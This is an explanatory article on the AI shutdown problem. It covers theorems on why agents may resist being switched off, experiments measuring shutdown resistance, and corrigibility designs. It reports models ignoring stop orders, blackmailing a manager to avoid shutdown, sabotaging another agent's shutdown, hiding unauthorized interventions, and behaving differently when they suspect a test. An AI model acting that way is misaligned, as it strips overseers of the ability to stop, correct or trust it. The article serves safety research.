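Thorstad questions this way of counting states. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten such states in the example with two rooms. One of them then has the highest reward in ten cases out of 12, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are practically the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict how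 an agent would respond to shutdown.

This objection is a convincing argument against reading the theorems as probabilities, but they still support the more modest conclusion that a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

It is also unclear whether a trained system tries to maximise its reward. Developers use rewards to adjust a model's behaviour during training, and the model may learn something quite different from "get more reward". *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has made this argument, and calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

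In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theory to goals that an agent learns in training. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that their result relies on the implausible assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal applies to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to obey stop orders in familiar situations will probably obey many unfamiliar ones, but an emergency stop needs to be more reliable than that.

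### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents whose choices fit together in certain ways, which show why this combination is difficult to achieve. Words such as "prefers" describe only how the agent acts and don't imply that it has feelings.

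**Preferences lead to interference.** In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and uses its predictions to judge its present actions.
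- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about the results.
- It doesn't care if probability moves between outcomes that it considers equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it rates X at least as highly as Y, and Y at least as highly as Z, then it rates X at least as highly as Z.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting that outcome instead of the other.

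Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Causing a press is also a problem, because an agent that can switch itself off whenever it likes is of little use to its operator.

**Useful agents have preferences about shutdown.** The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows why such an agent is hard to create. It keeps the First Theorem's conditions about other options and transitivity and adds completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two prospects and either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. If it rates X and Y equal, anything better than X must also be better than Y.

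Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can rank each short run exactly as good as at most one long run, so at most six pairs can be ties, and it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

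Suppose an agent that values finding facts is indifferent between finding three before an early shutdown and three before a late one. It then prefers finding four facts before a late shutdown to three before an early one, so it has a reason to prevent early shutdown. It also prefers finding three facts before an early shutdown to two before a late one, so it has a reason to cause early shutdown. An agent that couldn't tell three facts from four would have fewer such preferences, but it would also be worse at finding facts.

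**Patient agents will accept losses to interfere.** Interfering with a button takes time and resources, which might discourage an agent. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to do it. It again requires transitivity, completeness and indifference to what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed, and that it is patient enough to accept some loss now for a larger gain later.

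Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. This takes only modest patience, because it holds even if a fact found one step later counts for half as much. Suppose also that finding nothing at the second step is no better or worse for it than being shut down at that step. Then:

1. It prefers finding 0 facts and then 101 to finding 50 and then 0.
2. It rates finding 50 and then 0 equal to finding 50 and then being shut down.
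3. So it prefers finding 0 and then 101 to finding 50 and then being shut down.

It would therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second. A perfectly patient agent would give up 100. In other cases covered by the theorem, the agent would accept a loss to cause a shutdown. A very impatient agent would give up less to prevent or cause shutdown, but it would also be bad at any task whose benefits take time to arrive. Thornley concludes that more patient agents are potentially more useful but also more willing to accept losses to interfere.

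Developers could try to violate the third condition of the First Theorem by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training. The learned aversion also acts like the finite penalty in the worked example, so an unusually good opportunity might outweigh it. His theorems don't prove that a safe and useful agent is impossible, since an agent that violates one of the conditions might be both. Some proposed designs deliberately violate a condition, for example by giving up completeness.

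### Does being asked to stop change the calculation?

Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the effect a shutdown request can have on an agent's preferences. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but once he tells it to drop one, it prefers to drop it. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, then prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

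A shutdown request could change the agent's preference in two ways. The agent may care about following people's wishes, which would make ignoring a request worse than interfering when nobody has asked. Or it may treat the request as evidence of danger. In the worked example, if the request convinces the agent that finishing the task has a 20% chance of doing harm worth −10, and the task is otherwise still worth 1, then continuing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Being shut down is worth 0, so the agent prefers it.

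This works only if the system believes the warning and cares about the harm. An operator is most likely to need an emergency stop when the system has misunderstood the situation or is pursuing the wrong goal, which is also when it is most likely to dismiss a warning. Thorstad is concerned with human extinction and similar disasters, and he thinks a system could obey imperfectly and still be far from ignoring an emphatic warning of that kind. His argument is less reassuring about a stop order with smaller stakes, such as one to leave somebody's emails alone.

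### Goal-seeking, habit, imitation or confusion?

All these arguments depend on the system's choices serving some goal fairly consistently. A language model learns largely by predicting text and may not fit that description. If it carries on after a stop order, it may be seeking a goal, but there are at least three other explanations. It may continue because one step of a task nearly always followed another in its training. It may be imitating the many stories in which a machine refuses to be switched off. Or it may be confused about what the order means or who sent it.

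An experimenter can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What should reduce the resistance | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking | Making the unfinished work less valuable, or interference more costly | Rewording an order that the system already understands |
| Habit | Breaking the routine, for example by requiring a separate decision before the next step | How much the task is worth |
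| Imitation | Removing details that resemble a story about a rebellious machine | Whether shutdown would actually affect the task |
| Confusion | A clear, verified order that explains how to comply | How much work remains |

Another test is to tell the system that a different program will finish the task just as well. A system whose only goal is to get the task done then has no reason to avoid shutdown, while one that also has survival as a goal still has one. Thornley's theorems suggest a further test, in which shutting down would help achieve the system's goal. A system that consistently pursues its goal should then try to cause its own shutdown, but one that continues out of habit should not.

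In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a way to check that a stop order was genuine. Some models kept working even after the check succeeded, which doubt about the sender can't easily explain. Other cases look more like confusion. When a stop order mentioned that the budget was nearly used up, one model took this as a reason to finish the work quickly. In one of the three sets of tasks, about half of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason, which fits habit but doesn't establish it. Biyani and colleagues warn that the reasons a model states don't reveal its underlying motivation.

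Clearer instructions have also removed resistance in some tests. Thorstad describes work at Google DeepMind in which three leading models complied once researchers explained how to carry out the shutdown. They also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

Compliance in a shutdown test is harder to interpret than a clear pattern of resistance. A goal-seeking system that recognises the test might comply to avoid being retrained, then behave differently when it sees a real chance to keep running. Experimenters therefore need tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary work.

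## Do current AI models resist being shut down?

Some AI models resist shutdown in tests. Measured rates range from 0% to 97%, and the highest come from experiments in which shutdown would interrupt an unfinished task or carry out a threat against the model. When researchers sent signed stop orders to agents doing routine programming work, the agents failed to comply about 2% of the time.

### Maths problems with a shutdown in the middle

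The best-known experiment comes from Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), they ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A trial counted as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

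According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and given them no reason to think a shutdown would do anything but interrupt that work.

When the user's message also included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction, to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task, left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave this instruction priority over all others.

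Models were also consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. Schlatter and his co-authors had expected the instruction to work at least as well there, because developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt and train models to give those rules more weight than the user's requests. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97%. This is a problem for operators, because most of them would put such a rule in the system prompt.

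In a one-week project for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the original. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, so the two results are roughly compatible.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single artificial task. Thorstad adds that continuing harmed no one and that, once the models had clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, since it relies on the trials that put the instruction where it worked better.

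### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models were confused about their priorities, because the user had asked for the maths problems and, in effect, for the shutdown without saying which was more important.

They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting anything except immediately going ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first.

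| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Under the last two versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had finished the maths problems.

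The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to finish their work and that the experiment offered little evidence of a drive to survive. One of Palisade's authors replied that they had never claimed there was one, and agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But the author was not satisfied with that explanation and wanted to understand much better how training produces these motives.

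The remaining disagreement is whether a drive to finish tasks is reassuring. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, an operator can add a rule that puts shutdown first, and the DeepMind results suggest this works. Critics answer that the model has still worked out that staying on helps it finish its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. It could apply the same reasoning to other harmful behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit.

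For an operator, the reason a model resists may matter less than how hard it is to find wording that works. Palisade's researchers also tried to write clear instructions, but these worked less well than the DeepMind team's when that team tested them in its own setup. Both teams were experts who could run thousands of trials and revise the text, while an operator in an emergency gets one attempt.

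A model that complies with shutdown in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. With 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6%. The DeepMind team acknowledged that more runs or a modified test might bring the resistance back.

### Signed stop orders during programming work

Biyani and colleagues wanted tests that looked more like ordinary work, so they took records of agents doing programming tasks and inserted a stop order partway through. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the harness to check the order's digital signature.

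They tested seven models in three settings, with 50 tasks in each. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent. They ran each model on each task with six versions of the stop order, sent at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 tests. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

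| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Three models from Chinese developers, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, account for about 94% of the non-compliance in this table. Grok 4 was the most resistant model in Palisade's experiment, but a newer version of Grok almost always complied in this one. The two experiments are too different to show whether xAI fixed the problem or whether Grok 4 would also have done well here.

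The wording of the order had a large effect on some models. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the simplest orders, which just asked it to stop the task. Kimi failed to comply with 7.4% of orders that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company. Overall, the models complied most often when they were told that the team had cancelled the task, perhaps because there was no work left to protect.

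Most of the non-compliant agents on the two benchmarks issued the next command of their task instead of openly refusing. Only 17% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were postponements or refusals, compared with 70.5% on SWE-chat. An operator who watched only for refusals would therefore miss most cases of non-compliance on the benchmarks.

### What reasons did the agents give?

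On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for non-compliance was doubt about the order, which 38.6% of non-compliant responses called suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few of the agents that doubted the order used the tool that could have resolved their doubt. Qwen's non-compliance rate was 21.6% when the order came early in the task and 2.9% when it came near the end, mainly because Qwen expressed these doubts less often near the end.

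In a quarter to a third of the non-compliant responses in each setting, the agent cited unfinished work, saying that the task came first or was nearly done. In one case, Kimi confirmed that the signature on a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had fixed the bug but not yet submitted the fix. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the task to 1.2% near the end, when more of the agents said they had almost finished. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

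This pattern fits the goal-seeking explanation, because an agent that has nearly finished loses a result by stopping. It also fits the habit of completing a routine. A person asked to leave a computer with an unsaved document open might react the same way. Whatever the cause, an operator could reduce this kind of resistance by ensuring that a stop preserves finished work, as long as saving it can't delay the stop for long.

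Non-compliance is hardest to excuse when an agent confirmed the signature and still did not stop. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, but less than 1% of all tests in each setting.

### What did ShutdownMod leave out?

Some of the non-compliance on SWE-chat was little more than selecting the wrong option. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses, the agent agreed to stop and gave no reason for delay, but selected "postpone". Without these cases, the non-compliance rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.4%.

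A more serious limitation is that each test ended after one response, or two if the agent checked the signature, and the harness blocked any further work. An agent that would have stopped one command later therefore counts the same as one that would have continued for hours. An agent that would have kept working could also count as having stopped, because it only had to say that it would stop.

The experiment also gave the agents no chance to prevent the order from being sent. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would have a perfect score. All the tests involved software work, and the agents were pursuing assigned tasks. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently. In most cases, agents complied less often when the orders had no signature, so these figures don't apply to a stop order that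 an agent cannot verify.

### Interfering with another agent's shutdown

When an operator shuts down one agent in a group, the others may interfere. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, tested 17 models for this behavior. An agent interfered with the mechanism for shutting down a different agent in 38.3% of runs with several agents and in 8.4% of control runs, Financial Express reports.

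*KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment, reports that the researchers deliberately gave the agents no work that a shutdown would interrupt and only asked them to explore their surroundings. So the drive to finish a task, which explains much of Palisade's result, can't easily explain this one.

The agents interfered with a shutdown more often when it seemed permanent and when more agents were present. They interfered less when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to them, and much less when shutdown appeared routine in their environment. Explicitly banning interference reduced it but did not eliminate it.

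These changes look like what one would expect if the models were imitating stories, since the permanent shutdown of a companion resembles a scene in a story and routine maintenance does not. But a real tendency to protect familiar agents would produce some of the same results.

Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference. This points to the experiment's main weakness, which is that an agent with nothing to do except explore may take the shutdown mechanism to be the point of the exercise. Agents at work usually have something else to do. However, etailment also reports that interference rose again when the agents' task itself triggered the shutdown. This would matter to a company that used one AI agent to supervise others and shut them down.

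Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, and all seven acted to protect that model, Fortune (2026) reported. This shows that the behaviour isn't limited to one developer's models, but not how often each model did it, because a model that did it once would be counted the same as one that did it every time.

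### Blackmail in 96% of runs, or in 0.3%

Some of the most alarming figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models, each as an email agent in a fictional company. According to Lawfare, each model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and could read the company's emails and send its own. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that a manager planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

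VentureBeat reported that the highest blackmail rate was 96%. Anthropic calculated the rates from 100 runs per model. The researchers wanted to know whether models would resort to blackmail at all, so they built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The rates therefore don't measure how often models would blackmail someone in a real office.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and more varied set of scenarios. An AI model wrote them, and the researchers kept 1,396 after filtering out duplicates and unrealistic ones. The agent was never asked to do anything harmful, and it always had at least one acceptable way to solve its problem. But each scenario also contained a fact that might tempt the agent to misbehave, so the set was not quite typical of ordinary work.

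Across 21 agents, about 21% of runs ended in the misconduct the scenario was designed to test. The rate was 15.8% when the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions, and 26% when it could save effort by taking a shortcut.

The 15.8% figure from Chen and colleagues is a rate of misconduct, such as deception or leaking private data, under the threat of shutdown. They did not test whether the agent obeyed a stop order. An agent could leak a file and then shut down when told to, or refuse to shut down without committing the kind of misconduct they counted. Another AI model judged the results, but people who checked 60 of them agreed with its verdict on misconduct 95% of the time.

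Blackmail was the rarest kind of misconduct measured in the later study, at 0.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was tested in both studies and blackmailed the manager in 80% of Anthropic's runs. Even if it had accounted for every case in the later study, its rate there would have been only about 6%. Most of the gap between the two studies must therefore come from the scenarios rather than from differences between models.

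### Does a model behave better when it recognises a test?

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. The model blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. If other models behave in the same way, tests they recognise as tests will make them look safer than they are.

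But recognising a test can also increase resistance. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, and in 89% of the much smaller number with them. A model that treats getting around the shutdown as its real assignment will try harder to do it.

Other studies have found little effect either way. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 in one version of their scenarios that everything was real and in another that it was a simulation. The misconduct rate was 21.25% when the model was told the scenario was real and 18.75% when it was told it was a simulation. That is a difference of ten scenarios out of 400, which could easily be due to chance.

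*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would overrule their operator on a research project the models had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. It suspected a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and hid the intervention in seven of those and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it hid the intervention.

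ShutdownMod's tests on SWE-chat were probably the hardest for the agents to recognise as tests. Two other AI models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, and about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks. The agents' non-compliance rate on SWE-chat fell between their rates on the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that they hid widespread resistance on the more recognisable tests. However, the settings differed in other ways, and the agents may be better or worse than those two models at spotting a test.

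### A perfect score on an old test

The Jerusalem Post reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's scenario. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic had trained two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on invented situations similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

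Anthropic did not train its later models on such situations, so their perfect scores are better evidence of a real improvement. The scores are still not conclusive, because Anthropic published the blackmail test in 2025 and the training text of newer models may include descriptions of it.

Kutasov and colleagues also found evidence that imitation contributes to the behaviour. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after they trained it on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the character Anthropic wanted it to have.

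### Why do the figures differ so much?

The most important reason seems to be how strongly stopping conflicted with what the model was trying to do. The DeepMind researchers removed this conflict by sending the stop order after the maths problems were finished, and resistance disappeared. ShutdownMod's agents usually had unfinished work, but the test wasn't designed to make stopping seem especially bad. In Anthropic's scenario, the model faced a threat and had a way to avoid it.

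The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. In the same experiment, Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance fell from 72% to 2% when the researchers made one instruction stronger. A reported rate is therefore incomplete without the instructions the model received.

The studies also count different behaviors as resistance. Palisade counted only models that got past the shutdown and kept solving problems, while the DeepMind team counted any delay. ShutdownMod counted polite requests to postpone. Knecht and her colleagues counted actions to resist another agent's shutdown, and Anthropic counted instances of a crime that the model could commit to stay on.

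Finally, some researchers were searching for failures, while others were estimating how common they are. Lynch and colleagues revised their scenarios until they found serious misbehaviour, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. They warn that a low rate may only mean that they did not find the version of the scenario that would have made that model misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 interventions in 20 runs and its 1.1% non-compliance on Terminal-Bench accurately describe how it behaved in those tests, but neither figure is a general rate at which it defies its operator.

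### What do the tests say about systems in use?

The experiments show that some current models sometimes continue after a clear and genuine order to stop. Nobody has measured how often this happens across real deployments. Perez's incident records contain only two disputed cases of resistance, but an agent that quietly continues for a few more steps would rarely cause enough harm to appear in them.

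Yue's email agent would have counted as non-compliant in ShutdownMod because it kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. The agent may have been confused rather than resisting, but she lost the emails either way. The argument over whether models have a drive to survive therefore matters more for predicting future systems than for deciding whether to rely on a stop order today.

A model that obeys stop orders can still be dangerous before anyone gives one. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with at least 99.7% of signed stop orders in every setting, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on it.

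Small rates also add up when there are many agents. Suppose an operator sends a stop order to 700 agents, about the number that joined that attack, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring it. On average, about two will carry on, and the chance that all 700 stop is only about 12%. The agents might also influence one another, as they did on OpenAI's message board, in which case failures would come in groups.

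These figures apply to orders that the model itself has to carry out, not to a stop through a harness that the agents can't interfere with. The models in Palisade's experiment were able to resist because they could reach the shutdown mechanism.

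## Can a system be designed to accept shutdown?

Researchers have designed systems that accept shutdown and proved that some of the designs work under certain assumptions. Nobody has shown that any of them works in the most capable AI models. Perez writes that engineers have made real progress on shutdown resistance but have not found a robust solution.

The designs are for cases where a system might be able to interfere with its own shutdown, such as when an AI agent can edit the files that control its harness.

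### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who knows U and makes no mistakes will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative. With E standing for the average the robot expects, its choices are worth:

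- deciding alone: max(E[U], 0)
- letting the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the person decide never has a lower expected value than acting alone, because the person stops the action when it would be harmful. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action's value is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10, acting alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting the person decide replaces the −10 with 0, giving 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better with a working off switch.

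Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the robot believes about U, the action's value to the person, deferring to a person who makes no errors is never worse than not deferring. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating a press of the off switch as evidence about U. If it thought people pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to allow a press.

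People do make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2 once e is above 0.4, and the robot then acts without asking.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes from the person. If it thinks the action is good with probability q, where q is at least one half, the same calculation shows that it defers only while e is below 1 − q, which means the person has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, and a robot that is certain defers only to someone who never errs.

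A system is sometimes right to refuse shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning lets a robot that is confident in its own judgement ignore a competent operator, even when the robot is wrong.

One answer is to build robots that are appropriately uncertain about what a person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* supports this with a simulation of 1,000 decisions, in which a robot that used only its single best estimate of a person's wishes never deferred to the person. But too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

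### What if the robot mishears, or knows more?

A robot that might misunderstand the answer can also have a reason not to ask. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. It thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that, if the robot would confuse "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking.

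Neth also questions the assumption that a robot will always value additional information. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcome, and a robot that follows one may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading. A robot may also doubt that it will draw the right conclusion from what it learns.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files and has checked that a backup exists. Its operator can't see the check and knows that most such deletions are mistakes, so she would sensibly stop it. The agent therefore gets a better result by deleting the files without asking. The paper proves that when the person lacks some of the robot's information, the robot will sometimes avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two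 exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

In these models, avoiding shutdown benefits the person because the robot's goal is to serve her interests. An operator can't assume that a real system has that goal.

The off-switch game has apparently not been tried on a large AI model. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists only three shutdown proposals with experimental support, and the off-switch game is not one of them. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the robot's calculation in the game.

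### Utility indifference: compensating a system for being stopped

Another approach is to design the system so that it loses nothing by being shut down. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and three colleagues, examines this idea, called utility indifference. When someone stops the system, its score goes up by exactly what it would have expected to gain by continuing.

Suppose an agent expects 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. If it receives compensation of 10 for being shut down, it expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. The amount has to be exact, because the agent would still try to prevent the shutdown if the compensation were 9 and would try to cause one if it were 11.

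The weakness is that an agent indifferent to the shutdown button has no reason to maintain it. If the button's cable comes loose, reattaching it might lower the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not the button works, so it does better by leaving the cable loose. It might even cut the cable if that saved time. It also has no reason to save its work before a likely shutdown, because the compensation already covers the loss.

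Soares and his colleagues wanted more than indifference. Their aims, as Thorstad lists them, include a tendency to repair broken safety measures and to preserve people's ability to shut the system down as it changes. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* includes a similar requirement that an AI keep both the button and the part of its program that responds to it, even if it can rewrite itself. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and his colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed one of their five criteria, and concluded that the problem was still wide open.

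A designer could add a separate reward for keeping the switch in order. Even a small reward might be enough, because an agent compensated for being shut down has nothing to gain from avoiding it. The agent would neglect the switch only if maintaining it reduced its other rewards by more than this one added. But the designer would also have to set the size of this reward correctly.

Utility indifference depends on the designer being able to write the system's scoring rule and calculate the compensation. A large language model has no such rule that a developer could edit while the model is running. A method Hudson published in 2025 instead uses training for a similar purpose. As Cullen and colleagues describe it, the agent learns to act as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, which removes its reason to prevent one, but to accept the request when it arrives. Hudson's method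 is another of the three proposals with experimental support.

### Safely interruptible learning

A system that is still learning can come to avoid shutdown without planning to. Suppose a delivery robot earns 8 for taking a corridor and 10 for crossing a yard. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff stop the robot at the yard gate and send it back to the depot, where it earns 0. If the robot averages its results, it rates the yard at 5 and takes the corridor from then on. The staff wanted to keep it out of the rain, but they have taught it to avoid the place where they stop it.

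Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this bias in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They treated an interruption as a moment when a person overrides the learner's choice of action. Whether this biases the learner depends on how it updates its estimates:

- SARSA, a standard learning method, judges a step by the value of the action that actually came next. At the gate, that was crossing (10) half the time and going back (0) the other half, so it rates going to the gate at 5.
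- Q-learning judges a step by the value of the best action available next, even if something else happened. At the gate, the best action is crossing, so it rates going there at 10.

Q-learning therefore avoids the bias. A modified version of SARSA also avoids it by using the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one staff imposed.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that methods like Q-learning can learn the same best behaviour with interruptions as without them. The proof requires a limit on how often interruptions happen, because a robot that staff always stop at the gate never learns how much reward it would get for crossing the yard.

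A small simulated test that DeepMind published in 2017 fits the theory. A2C, an algorithm that learns from the actions actually taken, learned to disable its interruption button, while an algorithm based on Q-learning did not.

The drawback is that the robot also ignores anything the interruptions could have taught it. If staff stop it in the yard because it keeps bumping into people, it will still rate the yard highly. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats every stop as evidence. A reward that counted collisions could avoid the problem in the yard, but rewards often leave out something important, which is one reason operators need to interrupt.

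No one seems to have tested safe interruptibility on a large language model. Developers usually train these models with methods that, like A2C, learn from what the model actually did, so the Q-learning result does not cover them. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of the training data. But if operators mostly stop runs that are going badly, the remaining runs will make risky behaviour look better than it is.

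### No preference between a shorter and a longer run

Thornley's proof that useful agents will often have preferences about their own shutdown assumes that the agents can compare any two outcomes. He proposes training agents that don't meet this assumption. They would prefer a better run to a worse one of the same length, but have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

Thornley's agent has "no preference" between a longer and a shorter run in the sense that it chooses between them at random. This differs from rating them exactly equal, because an agent that did so would pick the longer run as soon as somebody improved it slightly. Thornley's agent would still choose at random.

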